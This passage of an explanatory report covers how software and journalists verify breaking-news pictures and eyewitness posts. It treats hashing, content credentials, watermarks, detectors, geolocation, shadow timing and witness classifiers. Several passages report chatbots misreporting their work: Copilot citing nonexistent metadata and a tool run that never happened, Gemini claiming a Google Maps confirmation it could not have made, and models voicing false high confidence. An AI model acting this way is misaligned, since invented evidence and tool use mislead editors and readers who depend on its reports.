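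In the simplest method, the software shrinks the picture to a small grid of gray squares, works out their average brightness, and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others. The example below uses a made-up photo, a three-by-three grid, and brightness values from 0 for black to 255 for white. The average for the original is 130, and all three squares in the top row are brighter than that, so they become 111. Real systems use longer codes, often 64 digits or more.

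| Picture | Brightness, row by row | Code | Digits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 210 190 / 180 60 170 / 50 40 70 | 111 101 000 | – |
| Darker, compressed copy | 185 198 176 / 168 55 150 / 48 35 62 | 111 101 000 | 0 |
| The same copy with a pale logo in one corner | 185 198 176 / 168 55 150 / 48 35 150 | 111 101 001 | 1 |
| Heavy crop that keeps only the bottom middle square | 20 70 30 / 60 50 20 / 25 65 20 | 010 110 010 | 5 |
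| Unrelated photo | 60 70 55 / 190 200 180 / 90 210 80 | 000 111 010 | 5 |

The software treats two pictures as copies if their codes differ in no more than a set number of digits. With a limit of one, it would catch the compressed copy and the copy with the logo but miss the heavy crop. Raising the limit to five would catch the crop but also match the unrelated photo, because their codes are equally far from the original's. Methods that compare small details handle crops better but need more computing. Because different pictures can have matching codes, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. They value hashing for manual investigations but don't think it can ever give high confidence by itself.

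No matching method can find a picture that isn't in its index. A first-time upload has no earlier copy to match. A video that has circulated for a week in a WhatsApp group will look new when it reaches X, and First Draft's guide warned that WhatsApp groups, Facebook groups and Discord channels are hard to search. Some platforms also block outside search engines from their posts. A platform's own summarizer has an advantage because the platform can hash every upload. X could recognize that a picture had been on X before, or that forty accounts had just posted the same one, but it would have no such record for Telegram. A match with an earlier date is therefore strong evidence that a picture is old, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that it is new.

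### Content credentials

Content credentials make it unnecessary to search for the original, because the record of a picture's origin travels with the file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The process works like this:

1. When a camera takes a picture or an AI tool generates one, the software writes a manifest, a record of what made the file and how. The manifest includes an exact hash of the content. The software then signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key.
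2. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds an entry that describes the change, and signs the new version.
3. To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones. If anybody has changed the picture or the manifest since the last signature, the check fails.
4. When somebody uploads the file, the platform may discard the manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can also break or remove it.

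A valid credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Young and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the content is true, and its value depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. People can also add credentials to an old file, with their own statements about where it came from. Young and colleagues also doubt signatures from conventional cameras that work offline, because the owner might tamper with the device that does the signing. They want files to be signed inside protected hardware. Version 2.3 of the standard introduced security levels so that software can distinguish well-protected signatures from poorly protected ones.

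Support has grown but remains patchy. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Sony's cameras can also sign pictures, and individual photographers can now buy a license to share the proof, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the camera saw a three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen, but as of December 2026 it works only for still images, a serious gap for breaking news, where much eyewitness material is video. Google, OpenAI and TikTok all use the C2PA standard, according to Gregory's *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). From January 2027, California law will require large platforms to keep and display provenance data where technically feasible.

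Apple chose its own system, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which it announced in September 2026. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA certifies a picture only after the phone's software has processed it, so a compromised phone could sign a fake. In Apple's system, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before any other part of the phone handles them. Apple's servers can later turn this "digital negative" into a viewable picture and sign it. The photographer also keeps the normal photo and can edit it without changing the reference image, which shows what the sensor recorded.

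The system also limits when the photo could have been taken. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and another after the photo, and Apple guarantees that the photo was taken between the two. If a photo supposedly shows an explosion from ten minutes ago, that would rule out a photo from last year. But the system doesn't use location data for verification, so somebody still has to establish where the explosion was.

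Gregory, who has worked on such tools at WITNESS for more than a decade, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. But he notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. If they don't, a photo of a fake image on a monitor would receive a valid signature, because the sensor did capture that image.

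The larger problem for a live summarizer is that few witnesses will have used the feature. It requires one of two expensive phones, and the user has to switch to a special mode before taking the picture, which someone photographing an attack is unlikely to do. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) adds that the feature wasn't available in China at launch, and that users in the EU could view reference images but not take them. If a summarizer ranked signed pictures far above unsigned ones, it would mostly favor professionals and enthusiasts.

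### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI tool adds to a picture by slightly changing its pixels. A matching decoder can find the signal even after someone has stripped the file's metadata. Google's SynthID is the most widely used watermark. OpenAI added it to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, and to its audio in July.

That summer, an AI image of Senator McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely before fact-checkers at Snopes found the SynthID watermark that exposed it as fake, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* notes that the watermark had survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms. Metadata would almost certainly have been lost in the process.

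A watermark helps only if the tool that made the picture adds one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X. The researchers found the SynthID watermark in 36 of them, or 18 percent, and in none of the real images they tested. They think the figure is low mainly because OpenAI was still rolling out the watermark and most of the images never had one. The figure therefore measures how many images were given the watermark, not how well it survives on X. OpenAI probably watermarks more of its images now, but a forger can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

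A forger can remove an invisible watermark. Young and colleagues cite methods that did this almost perfectly, with little damage to the picture. They expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat watermarks, signatures and hashing.

Software should read the result directly from the decoder, because a chatbot may misreport it. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini several times whether a picture from the White House carried Google's watermark. Gemini first reported finding technical markers of Google's AI in the picture, then called it "an authentic photograph". OpenAI offers developers an automatic check that avoids this problem. It returns a separate "detected" or "not_detected" result for C2PA data and for SynthID. In OpenAI's sample response, the file has valid C2PA data but no detectable watermark, so a summarizer should record both results.

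### AI-image detectors

Detectors look for traces that image generators leave by accident. They need no cooperation from the company that made the tool, so in principle they could catch the fakes that watermarks miss. But platforms process uploads in ways that make detection harder. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) reports that platforms typically convert a picture's format, resize it, enhance it, and compress it as a JPEG. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, and the marks it leaves often resemble the traces of a deepfake. Compression can also erase the fine detail that a detector needs.

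*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of five detectors on 2,000 images. The combination misclassified 106 of them, or 5.3 percent: it flagged 66 genuine images as fake and missed 40 fakes. The misclassified images were more compressed than the others, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36. Contrast, sharpness and size made no detectable difference. A feed full of screenshots and re-uploads would contain far more heavily compressed images, which the combination is more likely to misclassify.

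*LAION-Mobile* (2026), an audit of twelve detectors, is much more discouraging. Several detectors matched the results in their original papers, but only five did better than chance on modern AI images. Once tuned to modern images, those five wrongly flagged between 39 and 63 percent of 9,115 real smartphone photos. Even at the lower rate, a summarizer that discarded flagged pictures would lose nearly two in five genuine ones. The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the images used to set the threshold, so a vendor's advertised rate means little unless the vendor tested on similar files.

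In the study of images from X, the commercial detector Hive raised no false alarms on 200 real images and caught a large share of the fakes. That is a good result, but 200 images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 percent. Even that rate matters if fakes are rare. If a summarizer collects 1,000 pictures of an event and 20 are fake, a detector that catches 18 of the fakes and wrongly flags 1.5 percent of the real pictures will raise about 33 alarms, 15 of them false.

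Partly edited pictures are harder still to detect. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), one detector did worse on real photos altered with AI than on wholly generated images. It also gave one score for the whole image, without showing where the edit was. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) notes that video has received less attention than still pictures. Published scores may also be inflated, as *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates detectors' real-world performance.

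Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would miss much of the misinformation in a live feed. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) uses a test set of 10,866 AI-generated images and an equal number of real photos that people had posted with misleading captions. The correct test answer for those photos is "real", even though every one of them was misinformation as posted.

### The congressman's football photo

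On November 28, 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photo on X of himself and his father watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game. A Community Note soon appeared under it: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool" (quoted in Marsden, *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*, *Newsweek*). The next day Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the picture for privacy. He posted another version with those photos blocked out.

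In *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), Lead Stories ran both versions of the photo through OpenAI's tool on December 1. The tool found a SynthID watermark in the first version and none in the second. Hive rated the second as unlikely to contain AI-generated content. The blurring explanation rests partly on Khanna's word, but the second version supports it and lets anyone compare the two pictures.

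The tool correctly detected a real watermark, but the people who wrote the note wrongly concluded that AI had generated the whole image. OpenAI's own wording made this an easy mistake. OpenAI writes that its verification page looks for signs that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", which covers the blurring. But when the company announced the tool in May, it described the tool as a way to verify whether an image "was generated" by its products. PolitiFact got a more careful answer from Gemini about a fake picture of a California voter stuffing a ballot box, and quotes it as "edited or generated with Google AI".

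C2PA data could have prevented the confusion if the file had kept a detailed edit history. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where in a picture an edit was made. They also warn that somebody could cause the same problem deliberately by making authentic content look synthetic, which they call a reversal attack. An official who wants to discredit a real photo of police violence could pass it through an AI editor, make a trivial change, and circulate the watermarked copy. The note on Khanna's post also shows a weakness in relying on other people's checks, because a summarizer that treated Community Notes as settled, as Grok often does, would have repeated the error.

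The checks therefore support much narrower conclusions than users tend to draw from them:

| Check | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Search for earlier copies | A match from before the event shows that the picture is old | There is no match in the places searched |
| Credential from a camera | A trusted device recorded the picture, and any later signed edits are listed | Nothing follows, since most witnesses' files will have no credential |
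| Credential from an AI tool | The tool made or edited the file | A platform may have removed the data, or the tool may not add any |
| Watermark | A participating tool generated or edited at least part of the picture | The tool may not add watermarks, or the signal may be damaged |
| AI-image detector | The picture needs a closer look | The picture may still be fake, or real with a false caption |

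OpenAI says that a file in which its tool finds no signal may still have come from OpenAI, for instance because the file is too old or because cropping or compression weakened the watermark. Lead Stories therefore went slightly too far when it took the missing watermark in Khanna's second version as a sign that no OpenAI tool had processed it.

A rule that rejects any watermarked picture would already have rejected Khanna's, and it will soon reject more genuine pictures. Apple plans to add the SynthID watermark to most pictures that people edit on an iPhone, depending on the edit, in a software update due before the end of 2026. A genuine photo of a fire could then carry the same watermark as a fake because the witness blurred a child's face before posting it.

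## Can software establish where and when a picture was taken?

A genuine, unedited picture can come from a different city or year from the one a post claims. Journalists check for this with geolocation, which uses what a picture shows to work out where it was taken, and chronolocation, which uses shadows, weather and other clues to work out when. Software can help with both, but it poses a problem for a live summarizer because a model will name a place for almost any picture, and its answer sounds equally confident whether or not anything in the picture supports it.

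### Placing a picture by hand

The manual method has four steps:

1. List the clues. First Draft suggests phone numbers, license plates, business names, writing on banners, major roads, mountains and distinctive buildings. Road markings and the skyline help too.
2. Narrow the area. The language on a sign may point to a country, and an area code to a city.
3. Match at least two fixed features against satellite or street-level images, and check that they line up from one spot the way they do in the picture. First Draft's example combines an area code on a billboard with a cell tower on a hill and an oddly shaped roof in the foreground.
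4. Have a colleague repeat the search, ideally without knowing the first answer.

Software can misidentify a location when it relies on a single feature. The investigative group Bellingcat gave chatbots a photo of the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article. But the wheel in Scheveningen stands on a pier, so comparing the wheels' surroundings would have ruled the town out.

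First Draft's card for photos has five steps for location. Confirmed coordinates reach the fourth step, but if no satellite or street images of the area exist, a comparison with other photos from the scene reaches only the second. Old satellite images may not match the picture, because a war or a hurricane can change a landscape within minutes. When the picture shows rubble, a verifier often needs to know what stood there before, which Google Earth's older images show.

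The work is slow compared with automated summarizing. PhotoMappers, an American volunteer project, has located disaster photos for emergency managers since 2017. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the volunteers located 457 pictures in three days during Hurricane Ian in 2022. Some pictures also contain too little information to establish where or when they were taken. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (2025) describes 50 test cases, nearly all about attacks and explosions, many of them in Gaza and Ukraine. The sample solutions could establish the place in 70 percent of cases and the time in only 30 percent.

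### Working out the time

The upload time is only the latest time a picture could have been taken. Dated changes in the scene narrow the range. If the background shows a shop that opened in May and a tower that came down in July, the picture was taken between those two events. Weather records can rule out particular days.

Shadows can give the hour. Suppose a video supposedly shows a protest in Madrid on September 22. A verifier has already found the street, where a signpost 3 meters tall casts a shadow 4 meters long. The sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon, follows from the ratio of the two:

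elevation = arctan(height ÷ shadow length) = arctan(3 ÷ 4) ≈ 36.9°

On that date the sun is at that angle over Madrid at about 11:35 a.m. and again at about 4:41 p.m. A verifier can find these times with a tool such as SunCalc, which shows the sun's position for a given place and day. The shadow points northwest in the morning and northeast in the afternoon, so the verifier can tell which time is right by comparing the shadow with the direction of the street on a map.

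The hard part is measuring the shadow. An error of 10 percent in its length moves the answer by about 20 minutes:

| Shadow length | Sun's elevation | Possible times |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 m | 39.8° | 11:55 a.m. or 4:20 p.m. |
| 4.0 m | 36.9° | 11:35 a.m. or 4:41 p.m. |
| 4.4 m | 34.3° | 11:18 a.m. or 4:58 p.m. |

The method is much weaker near midday, because the sun's elevation changes by only about two degrees in the hour on either side of its highest point. The formula also requires an upright object, level ground and a shadow visible to its tip. Perspective makes a shadow look shorter when it points toward or away from the camera. The method cannot be used at night or under heavy cloud, when there are no shadows to measure.

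The calculation also needs a date. On June 21 the same signpost would cast the same shadow at about 10:15 a.m. and 6:20 p.m., and in late March the sun takes almost the same path as in late September. So a shadow can't prove that a video is from today, but it can show that a claim is false. In late December the sun over Madrid never rises above about 26 degrees, so a video with this shadow can't be from Christmas week.

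Once someone has measured the shadow, an ordinary program can do the remaining calculations, and researchers have automated the measuring too. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 program that worked out the sun's position from a single shadow, compared it with the position expected at the claimed time and place, and caught 91.5 percent of falsified photos.

General-purpose models do much worse when they estimate from the picture alone. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, on 1,455 photos from 80 countries. The best model got the time of day right to within an hour for 34 percent of the photos, compared with 58 percent for geology and geography graduates and 42 percent for undergraduates. GPT-5-mini stayed below 25 percent whatever kind of clue a photo offered, including visible shadows. In 16 percent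 of cases, the hour it gave did not fit the kind of daylight it had named. At dawn and dusk, models sometimes confused sunrise with sunset and were off by 11 hours. Models did better at naming the month, which the best model got right for 48 percent of the photos and the graduates for 46 percent. Many of the photos came from public websites, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2.

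A summarizer should pass shadow measurements to a solar calculator and save the result, because a chatbot's answer may describe a calculation that was never run. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes Microsoft's Copilot analyzing a news photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot's answer cited metadata that didn't exist and described using Bellingcat's shadow tool. It attributed the picture to a man named John Smith and gave the location as Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

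### How often do models name the right place?

In early 2025, models quickly got better at working out where pictures were taken. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat wrote in April that they had improved dramatically since 2023. He compared the change to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one, which does the same job faster, though someone still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

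Bellingcat's August 2025 test is small, but it does the most to rule out pictures the models had memorized. Bellingcat's staff used their own holiday photos and dropped five of the original 25 because an earlier article had published them. They scored 24 models' answers from 0 to 10 and did not measure distances. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model that had come first two months earlier but had since been withdrawn by OpenAI. A newsroom that builds a check around one model can lose access to that model or find that its replacement is worse.

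The most recent large test of distance error is *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). It asked Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol for the coordinates of 4,536 Flickr photos. Gemini came within a kilometer for 24 percent of them and GPT for 17 percent. Gemini's median error was between 25 and 200 kilometers, and GPT's was between 200 and 750. On 5,000 street-level pictures, both medians were between 200 and 750 kilometers. Gemini named the right country for 66 percent of these pictures and GPT for 58 percent.

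Both models also came within a kilometer for 6 to 7 percent of the street-level pictures, but they could have gotten most of those by reading GPS coordinates, which the camera had printed in 274 of the 5,000 frames. The Flickr photos were public, so the models could have seen them, with their locations, in training. When the researchers checked for this, only about half a percent of each model's Flickr guesses fell within 10 meters of the true spot, compared with 14 percent for a system whose database contained some of the test photos. The two models therefore probably had not memorized many exact locations.

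Systems built for geolocation have a different problem. Many of them look up similar photos in a large database, and Jiang and colleagues found that in four of five common tests, more than half the test pictures came from people whose other photos were in that database or in the training data. One such system, GeoRanker, placed 33 percent of the Flickr photos within a kilometer of where they were taken. That fell to 12 percent when the researchers removed everything by the test photographers from its database, but only to 25 percent when they removed the same number of photos chosen at random, apart from copies of the test photos. Part of the advertised accuracy therefore came from recognizing the photographer's habits and camera. A witness to an explosion will usually have no photos in the database, so 12 percent is the relevant figure.

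In one test, chatbots did poorly even on news photos, which ought to be easier because a chatbot with web access can look them up. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten widely published agency photos of news events. Only 14 of 280 queries produced the right place, date and photographer. The best model, a version of GPT-5, got all three right for just over a quarter of the photos. Requiring the photographer's name makes the test harder than a check of place alone, and the chatbots were best at places. But a quick reverse image search would have found the answers, and the pictures may well have been in the training data too.

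The test also showed why the chatbots failed. Most of them described the picture in words and then searched for those words. Grok placed a photo of the 2024 Valencia floods in Venice, Italy, because it gave too much weight to a T-shirt with "Venice Beach" on it. The chatbots were useful in other cases. Most could read an out-of-focus sign in a photo of a Los Angeles protest, which led them to the exact spot.

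### From a guess to a proof

All these scores measure how well software guesses a location. The software picks the most likely place from many candidates, and it can be right for reasons that nobody can inspect. Proving where a picture was taken means matching two of its features to dated satellite or street images, then identifying a position from which both features look as they do in the picture. Another person can check the match on a map and dispute it. Editors need this proof because a model that names the right city nine times out of ten doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

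AI models are much closer to people at guessing where a picture was taken than at explaining which clues show it. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people work out where a Street View scene is, wrote down the clues they used in 500 scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91 percent of the scenes, and the players did so for 90 to 97 percent. The researchers then scored how well each model's list of clues matched the experts' lists, on a scale of 0 to 100. The experts averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. A language model that was given the answer but not the picture scored 18, and some smaller models that were given the picture scored only slightly higher. Street View scenes are public, so the models may have seen some of them before.

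The models tended to pick a country first and then find reasons for it. Even the best ones invented road signs and buildings. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to read a faint word on a bus stop and then wrote that a search on Google Maps "confirms this exact location", although it had no access to Google Maps. The country was right, so an accuracy test would have counted the answer as a success. The models also missed small details that the players relied on, such as the pattern of dashes along the edge of a Norwegian road, possibly because the software shrinks pictures before the model processes them.

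Verification can also start from a claimed place, as it usually does with a captioned post. Zhang and Wang tested this by giving five models street-level pictures from 30 cities and asking whether each was taken within 150 meters of a named place. In the false claims, the named place was up to six kilometers away.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of those false acceptances with stated confidence of 0.8 or more |
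|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100% |

Gemini was about 2.7 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. If half the claims in a feed were true, about 27 percent of those Gemini accepted would still be false. Its stated confidence would not help an editor find these errors, since it expressed high confidence in nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5, the exception, seldom expressed high confidence when it wrongly accepted a claim, but it also rejected more than half the true ones. No model could separate true claims from false ones well when the false location was only one or two streets away. The pictures came from a public collection, and the study doesn't rule out that the models had already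 seen them.

A more promising use of software is to search for the matching image and leave the decision to a person. Li and colleagues built a system that compares a disaster photo with street and satellite images and ranks the possible matches. The right match came first for 41 percent of the PhotoMappers pictures and among the first ten for 69 percent, but an editor can only find it this way if it is in the collection. The share of pictures with the right match ranked first varied by year, from 25 to 65 percent. Li and colleagues also compared models' reasoning about the matches with human judgments, and the better model agreed 67 percent of the time. It had most trouble with details specific to one place, which are the details needed to prove where a picture was taken. They conclude that people should keep deciding the ambiguous and consequential cases.

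None of these systems reliably produces a complete proof. Software can already do much of the manual method's first two steps, listing clues and narrowing the area, and part of the third. A summarizer could support every claim about a picture's location with a link to the map image and a marked pair of matching features, and treat the location as unconfirmed when it can't provide both.

### Old footage with a new caption

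In wars and riots, the usual problem is real footage from another place or year, such as the footage of a Glasgow fire that two chatbots placed in Tel Aviv. Such footage is hard to identify by sight because explosions, smoke and burning cars look much the same everywhere, and signs and rooflines are hard to see at night. Even a sharp picture can be ambiguous. In the Tow Center's test, one chatbot mistook a photo of a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for a picture of shelling damage in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

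A plausible caption makes this worse by supplying an answer when the picture doesn't. In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang told the models that a photo was taken near a named place, which was true but imprecise. At sites where the models did poorly without help and the named place was up to three kilometers away, the typical answer was as far from the true location as the hint was, so the models were in effect repeating the hint. Warning the models that the user might be mistaken improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points when the picture was informative, but made no measurable difference when it wasn't. Making them fill in a checklist of visual evidence didn't help either.

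All those hints were true, so the experiment doesn't show how much a false caption would mislead a model. When Zhang and Wang swapped in a picture from another continent, four of the five models wrongly accepted the claimed location at most 3.5 percent of the time. But those pictures were street scenes, mostly in daylight, and a few seconds of footage of flames would give a model far fewer clues to the location.

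Software should estimate where a picture was taken before processing the caption, and only then compare the two. A match is some evidence for the caption if the model reached it independently, but a model that has already processed the caption may only be repeating it. This check doesn't catch a wrong year, because footage of last year's riot in the same square will show the same buildings. Any confirmation of place therefore also needs a search for older copies and at least one clue to the date.

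A precise match can also endanger the person who filmed. Lining up two rooftops often identifies the balcony where the camera was, and during a crackdown or a shooting the witness may still be there. Models make it easier for anyone to find that person. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists stalking and surveillance among the dangers. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a method that combined several models located unprotected photos with a median error of 3.7 kilometers, and placed about one in six within a kilometer. A summarizer can keep the coordinates in its verification record and tell readers only the district, which is usually enough to follow the event.

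## Can software tell whether the poster was there?

Someone who has never visited a city can post a genuine, recent video filmed on the street named in its caption. A text post may have no picture to check. In both cases, the verifier has to find out whether the poster was there, which is the purpose of the first-hand test. Software can collect most of what an account has posted publicly, but it can't establish much about what the account's owner saw unless somebody asks them.

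### How journalists apply the test

The verifier starts by checking whether the uploader is the person who recorded the event. First Draft recommends searching for a post's text to find other accounts that have posted it, and looking up the username and profile picture on other sites. If three accounts have posted "I can see the smoke from my kitchen" word for word, at least two of them copied it.

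Earlier posts may show whether the account holder had a reason to be there. Someone who has complained for months about parking at a hospital could well have been outside it when a fire broke out. An account that usually posts from another country, or is only hours old, needs more checking. But tourists witness things too, and some people open an account because of what they have just seen. First Draft is also cautious about bot detection. Many tools treat 50 posts a day as a sign of automation, though plenty of people post more. A daily gap for sleep is a better sign of a human, but anyone can schedule posts to imitate one.

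The journalist then contacts the person, preferably in private, before claiming anything about who they are. The journalist can ask what happened just before and after the recording, what was behind the camera, and whether the person has other frames. Suppose a woman posts ten seconds of a warehouse fire and says a closed bakery and a bus stop were behind her. The journalist can check both on a map. Someone who had copied the clip would have to work out where the camera stood to answer, and still couldn't supply the minute before the clip starts.

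A post contains only what the poster chose to include, but a journalist who interviews the poster can ask for details that aren't in any public copy and check them against a map, a weather record or the original file. The answers also clarify short posts. "Shots at the station", for example, could mean that the poster saw a gun, heard bangs or read about it in a group chat.

A hoax from January 2026 shows how much an interview can add, though the poster claimed to be a company insider, not a witness to breaking news. An anonymous Reddit post, which received 86,000 upvotes, claimed that a food delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from the neediest. Casey Newton messaged the poster and describes the exchange in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats badge and then an 18-page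 technical document, which fooled Newton at first. When Newton asked for a colleague who could help explain it, the poster replied "Not really". Gemini then found Google's watermark in the badge photo. Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, and the poster said goodbye and deleted his account on the messaging app. By then, some news outlets had already given the allegations credibility, according to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026).

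### Motives and jokes

First Draft suggests checking whether the person supports a cause or has ties to a government or company. The answers mostly help a verifier decide what else to ask. For example, an activist's video of a police charge may be genuine but begin just after somebody threw a bottle, so the verifier should ask for the earlier footage.

Verifiers can often reject a post without learning the motive behind it. The badge in the Reddit hoax, for example, was fake whatever the poster's motive. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator told Platformer that he assumed the hoax was just a prank, but that Russian influence operations also use bogus leads to waste reporters' time.

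Jokes are a different problem because the poster may not be trying to deceive anyone. The fans who posted that Klay Thompson was shooting bricks expected other fans to understand. Software can look for a parody label in the profile, earlier jokes, and replies that play along. It can also work out what the poster would have seen if the post were literally true, and check whether the post claims they saw it. Current models would probably use this check correctly on the bricks posts. They would have more trouble, as would an editor from another city, with a commuter complaining about traffic who posts, deadpan, "the bridge has collapsed again."

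### Finding witnesses by their words

Before language models, researchers tried to identify witnesses automatically, mostly from the text of tweets. *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering* (Zubiaga, 2018) reviews this work. The classifiers counted first-person pronouns, words for time and place, and exclamation marks. One team sorted accounts into those reporting a direct observation, those affected by the event, those relaying reports from either, and everyone else. A live summarizer needs to distinguish direct observers from accounts relaying reports, but their posts can look almost identical.

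Researchers usually report two figures for such a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the classifier finds.

| Target | Clues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from within 19 km of the Boston Marathon bombing | Words and grammar | 86% | 81% |
| Tweets from within 20 km of a point in Manhattan during Hurricane Sandy | Words and grammar | 95% | 83% |
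| Witness accounts | Words and grammar | 80% | 59% |
| Witness accounts | Images | 98% | 94% |

The first two rows come from *Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises* (Morstatter, Lubold and colleagues, 2014). Despite the title, its classifier looked for anyone in the affected region, including people who followed the bombing on television from a Boston suburb. Some of its best clues, such as "I'm safe", would probably work in other disasters, but the most useful single word for Hurricane Sandy was another user's handle, which would not. The last two rows come from Zubiaga's review. The image results look excellent, but the researchers used only tweets with a location tag, which are a small fraction of the total.

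First-person wording is also a poor guide to presence. An and Weber (2015), in *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"*, built a classifier to separate people's own reports of flu or job loss from general talk about them. It kept a little over half of the tweets on each topic. But the people who labeled its training examples could count "My brother got fired" as a first-person report, because it describes something that happened to a real person. The equivalent post about a shooting would be "my cousin heard shots", which someone could write without having been there.

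Account behavior also gives clues about whether the poster was there. During the Occupy Wall Street protests, a classifier that used signals such as retweets and follower growth found 68 percent of the users who were on the ground. These signals take time to build up, so they would help little in the first ten minutes. Zubiaga also warns that methods that favor popular accounts miss witnesses with few followers.

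Recent research with language models has mostly addressed a related task. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (2024) tested how well models sort tweets into ten categories, such as warnings, sympathy, and displaced people. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) has a model sort tweets by the kind of claim they make, then assesses how uncertain the claims are. Both methods classify the content of a post. "Families are sleeping in the school gym" belongs in the same category whether the author is in the gym or watching the news. A current model could also look for signs that the author was there. It would rarely mistake a brother's presence for the author's, but it couldn't tell from the text whether the author was telling the truth.

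### Why most flagged posts don't come from witnesses

Witnesses are hard to identify even with a good classifier because they are so rare. In one set of crises that Zubiaga describes, researchers found 401 witness tweets among 118,700, or about 0.3 percent.

Suppose a summarizer collects 100,000 posts about an event, and 300 of them come from witnesses. A classifier catches 90 percent of the witness posts, which is 270. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 99,700, which is 4,985. It therefore flags 5,255 posts, about 5 percent of which come from witnesses. For half of the flagged posts to come from witnesses, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than three in every thousand of the other posts.

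Published precision figures are too high for a real feed when the test data contain a much larger share of witnesses. Morstatter and colleagues tested their classifier on equal numbers of tweets from inside and outside the region, but the true share from inside was 2.1 percent for Boston and 2.5 percent for Sandy. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on the full collections, its precision would fall from 86 to about 11 percent for Boston, and from 95 to about 31 percent for Sandy.

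If one post in 20 on a list comes from a witness, the share of witness posts is still about 17 times as large as in the raw feed. An editor with time to message 20 people on the list would expect to reach one witness, and a second check could improve the odds. The last row of this table assumes that the second check is software that looks for earlier posts from the area, and that it keeps 80 percent of the witnesses and 5 percent of everyone else.

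| Stage | Witness posts | Other posts | Share from witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 300 | 99,700 | 0.3% |
| After the text classifier | 270 | 4,985 | 5% |
| After the account check | 216 | 249 | 46% |

In practice the second check would help less than this, because the two checks make some of the same errors. A local resident who comments on the news from home may sound like a witness and have a long history of posts from the area. Even if 46 percent of the remaining posts came from eyewitnesses, a summarizer that presented all of them as eyewitness accounts would be wrong more often than right.

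### Asking people automatically

In 2015 researchers in Italy tested a system called HERMES that messaged likely witnesses. Avvenuti, Bellomo and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Towards better social crisis data with HERMES*. It worked in five steps:

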